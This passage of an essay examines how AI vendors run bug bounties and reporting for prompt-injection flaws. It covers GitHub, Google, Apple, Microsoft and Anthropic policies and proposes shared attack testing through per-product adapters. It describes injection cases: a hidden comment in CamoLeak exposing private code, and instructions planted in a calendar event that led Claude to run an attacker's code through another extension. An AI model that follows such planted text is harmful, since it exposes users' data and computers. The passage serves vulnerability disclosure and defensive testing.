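OpenAI's minimum success rate helps its staff reproduce a report, but it excludes some serious attacks, since an attacker whose emails rarely work can send more of them. Researchers also have difficulty showing that a rate is above 50%. For example, five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

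GitHub's approach depends on where it thinks the user's responsibility begins. In May 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* said that users are responsible for choosing which content to trust, including text they choose to give to an AI tool. This is reasonable when someone downloads and runs a stranger's program, but less convincing for CamoLeak, where the victim had no fair chance to judge the hidden comment. CamoLeak would probably still qualify for a bounty today because it exposed private code, but a researcher who read only the May post might not report a similar vulnerability.

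Vendors have good reasons not to pay for every successful injection. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that Google excluded jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session and because it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak. The first reason doesn't apply to indirect injections, which affect someone other than the attacker, but duplicates are still hard to identify. A vendor that paid for every rewording could spend a lot of money without learning how to fix anything.

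Vendors also receive too many reports. GitHub says that submissions showing no real security impact have risen sharply. It has split its bounty into a public programme and a better-paid, invitation-only one, according to TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). Apple responded to a similar flood by limiting the number of open reports, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). Checking a finding can now take more effort than producing it, so vendors have a strong reason to demand a working attack.

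The drawback is that a researcher who finds one link of an attack chain may have no reason to report it. One person might discover that an allowed domain will fetch any address but have no way to plant text, while another can plant text but can't get data out. The vendor may then hear about the problem only when one person finds both links. A small reward for reporting a faulty control, even without a full exploit, would help. GitHub does something similar by sending branded merchandise to people whose low-risk reports lead to a fix.

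### Flaws that belong to several companies, or to none

A CVE entry works best when one product has a flaw in certain versions and a later version fixes it. A model's tendency to follow planted text has no such fix. The flaw that OX Security reported in the Model Context Protocol poses a different problem, because each of its CVE entries covers a separate product. *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that LiteLLM and Bisheng had released patches while Windsurf's flaw remained open. OX had asked Anthropic to fix the protocol or its development kits, for example with a list of permitted commands, but Anthropic reportedly declined. LiteLLM's users can learn from its CVE entry that they need to update, but users of a product that nobody has examined get no such warning.

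Even deciding where to send a report can be difficult. GitHub handles flaws in Copilot's command-line program, but sends reports about Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer Copilot, sends reports of flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. OpenAI's programme covers attacks on OpenAI's own products. A researcher who finds that an OpenAI model is unusually easy to mislead inside Microsoft's Copilot, but can't show any harm to a user, might therefore get no reward from either company.

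It may not be obvious who is responsible for a dangerous combination of tools. The security company LayerX planted instructions in a calendar event and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Claude could then run the attacker's code on the user's computer through another extension. Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". But Anthropic had accepted a report from Koi Security about flaws in three of Anthropic's own extensions and rated them high severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

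The most likely explanation is that the flaws Koi found were in specific software that Anthropic could repair, while LayerX's attack depended on which extensions a user had installed together. Few users will think to check whether a calendar and a code-running tool are safe in combination. The company that makes the harness is better placed to check, and it could, for example, require approval before text from a calendar can lead to a command.

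Better reports would help each company tell whether it is affected. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most ask for the model's name but don't ask in a standard form for its version or the product the reporter used. Claude, for instance, is available through Anthropic's website and API and through other companies' products, such as Cursor, so a report that names only Claude doesn't identify the harness. For an attack on an application, the reporter should also give the connected tools, the approval settings and the number of attempts and successes.

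Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Reporters don't have to fill in a different form for each company, but each recipient still has to test its own product.

### Central testing with local adapters

Small companies have a good case for leaving the testing to someone else. A five-person team that adds a chatbot to its website probably has no one who knows both language models and offensive security, and it can't train an attacker like GPT-Red. A model developer, a public institute or a specialist company could spread the cost over thousands of products and see patterns that no single builder would notice.

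But a central tester usually can't access the private components of an application. It doesn't know the system prompt, can't call the company's internal tools and may have no legal right to read customers' emails. Even with a description of all three, it would be testing a reconstruction instead of the real product.

The two can share the work if the centre maintains the attacker and each builder writes an adapter, a small program that connects the attacker to a test copy of the product. The adapter needs to do four things:

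1. Plant a given text in a given source, such as an email or a calendar event.
2. Send the assistant a user's request.
3. Report which tools ran, what changed and which outside addresses the application or browser contacted.
4. Reset everything for the next test.

The central attacker then writes and revises the texts without needing the source code or any real customer data. The builder can run the attacker on its own computers, keep the detailed results private, and send back the technique, the model version and the counts of attempts and successes. The same arrangement works inside a large company. Suppose an attacker takes 200 hours to build and each adapter takes 20. If fifty product teams each built both, they would need 11,000 hours in total. If they shared one attacker, they would need 1,200.

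Sharing an attacker also spreads mistakes. If the attacker never tries a certain technique, all fifty products may have the same untested weakness. A faulty reset like the one Chen found could spoil the results for every product. Each team should therefore occasionally plant a known flaw in its test copy, for example by turning off approval for outgoing mail, and check that the shared attacker finds it.
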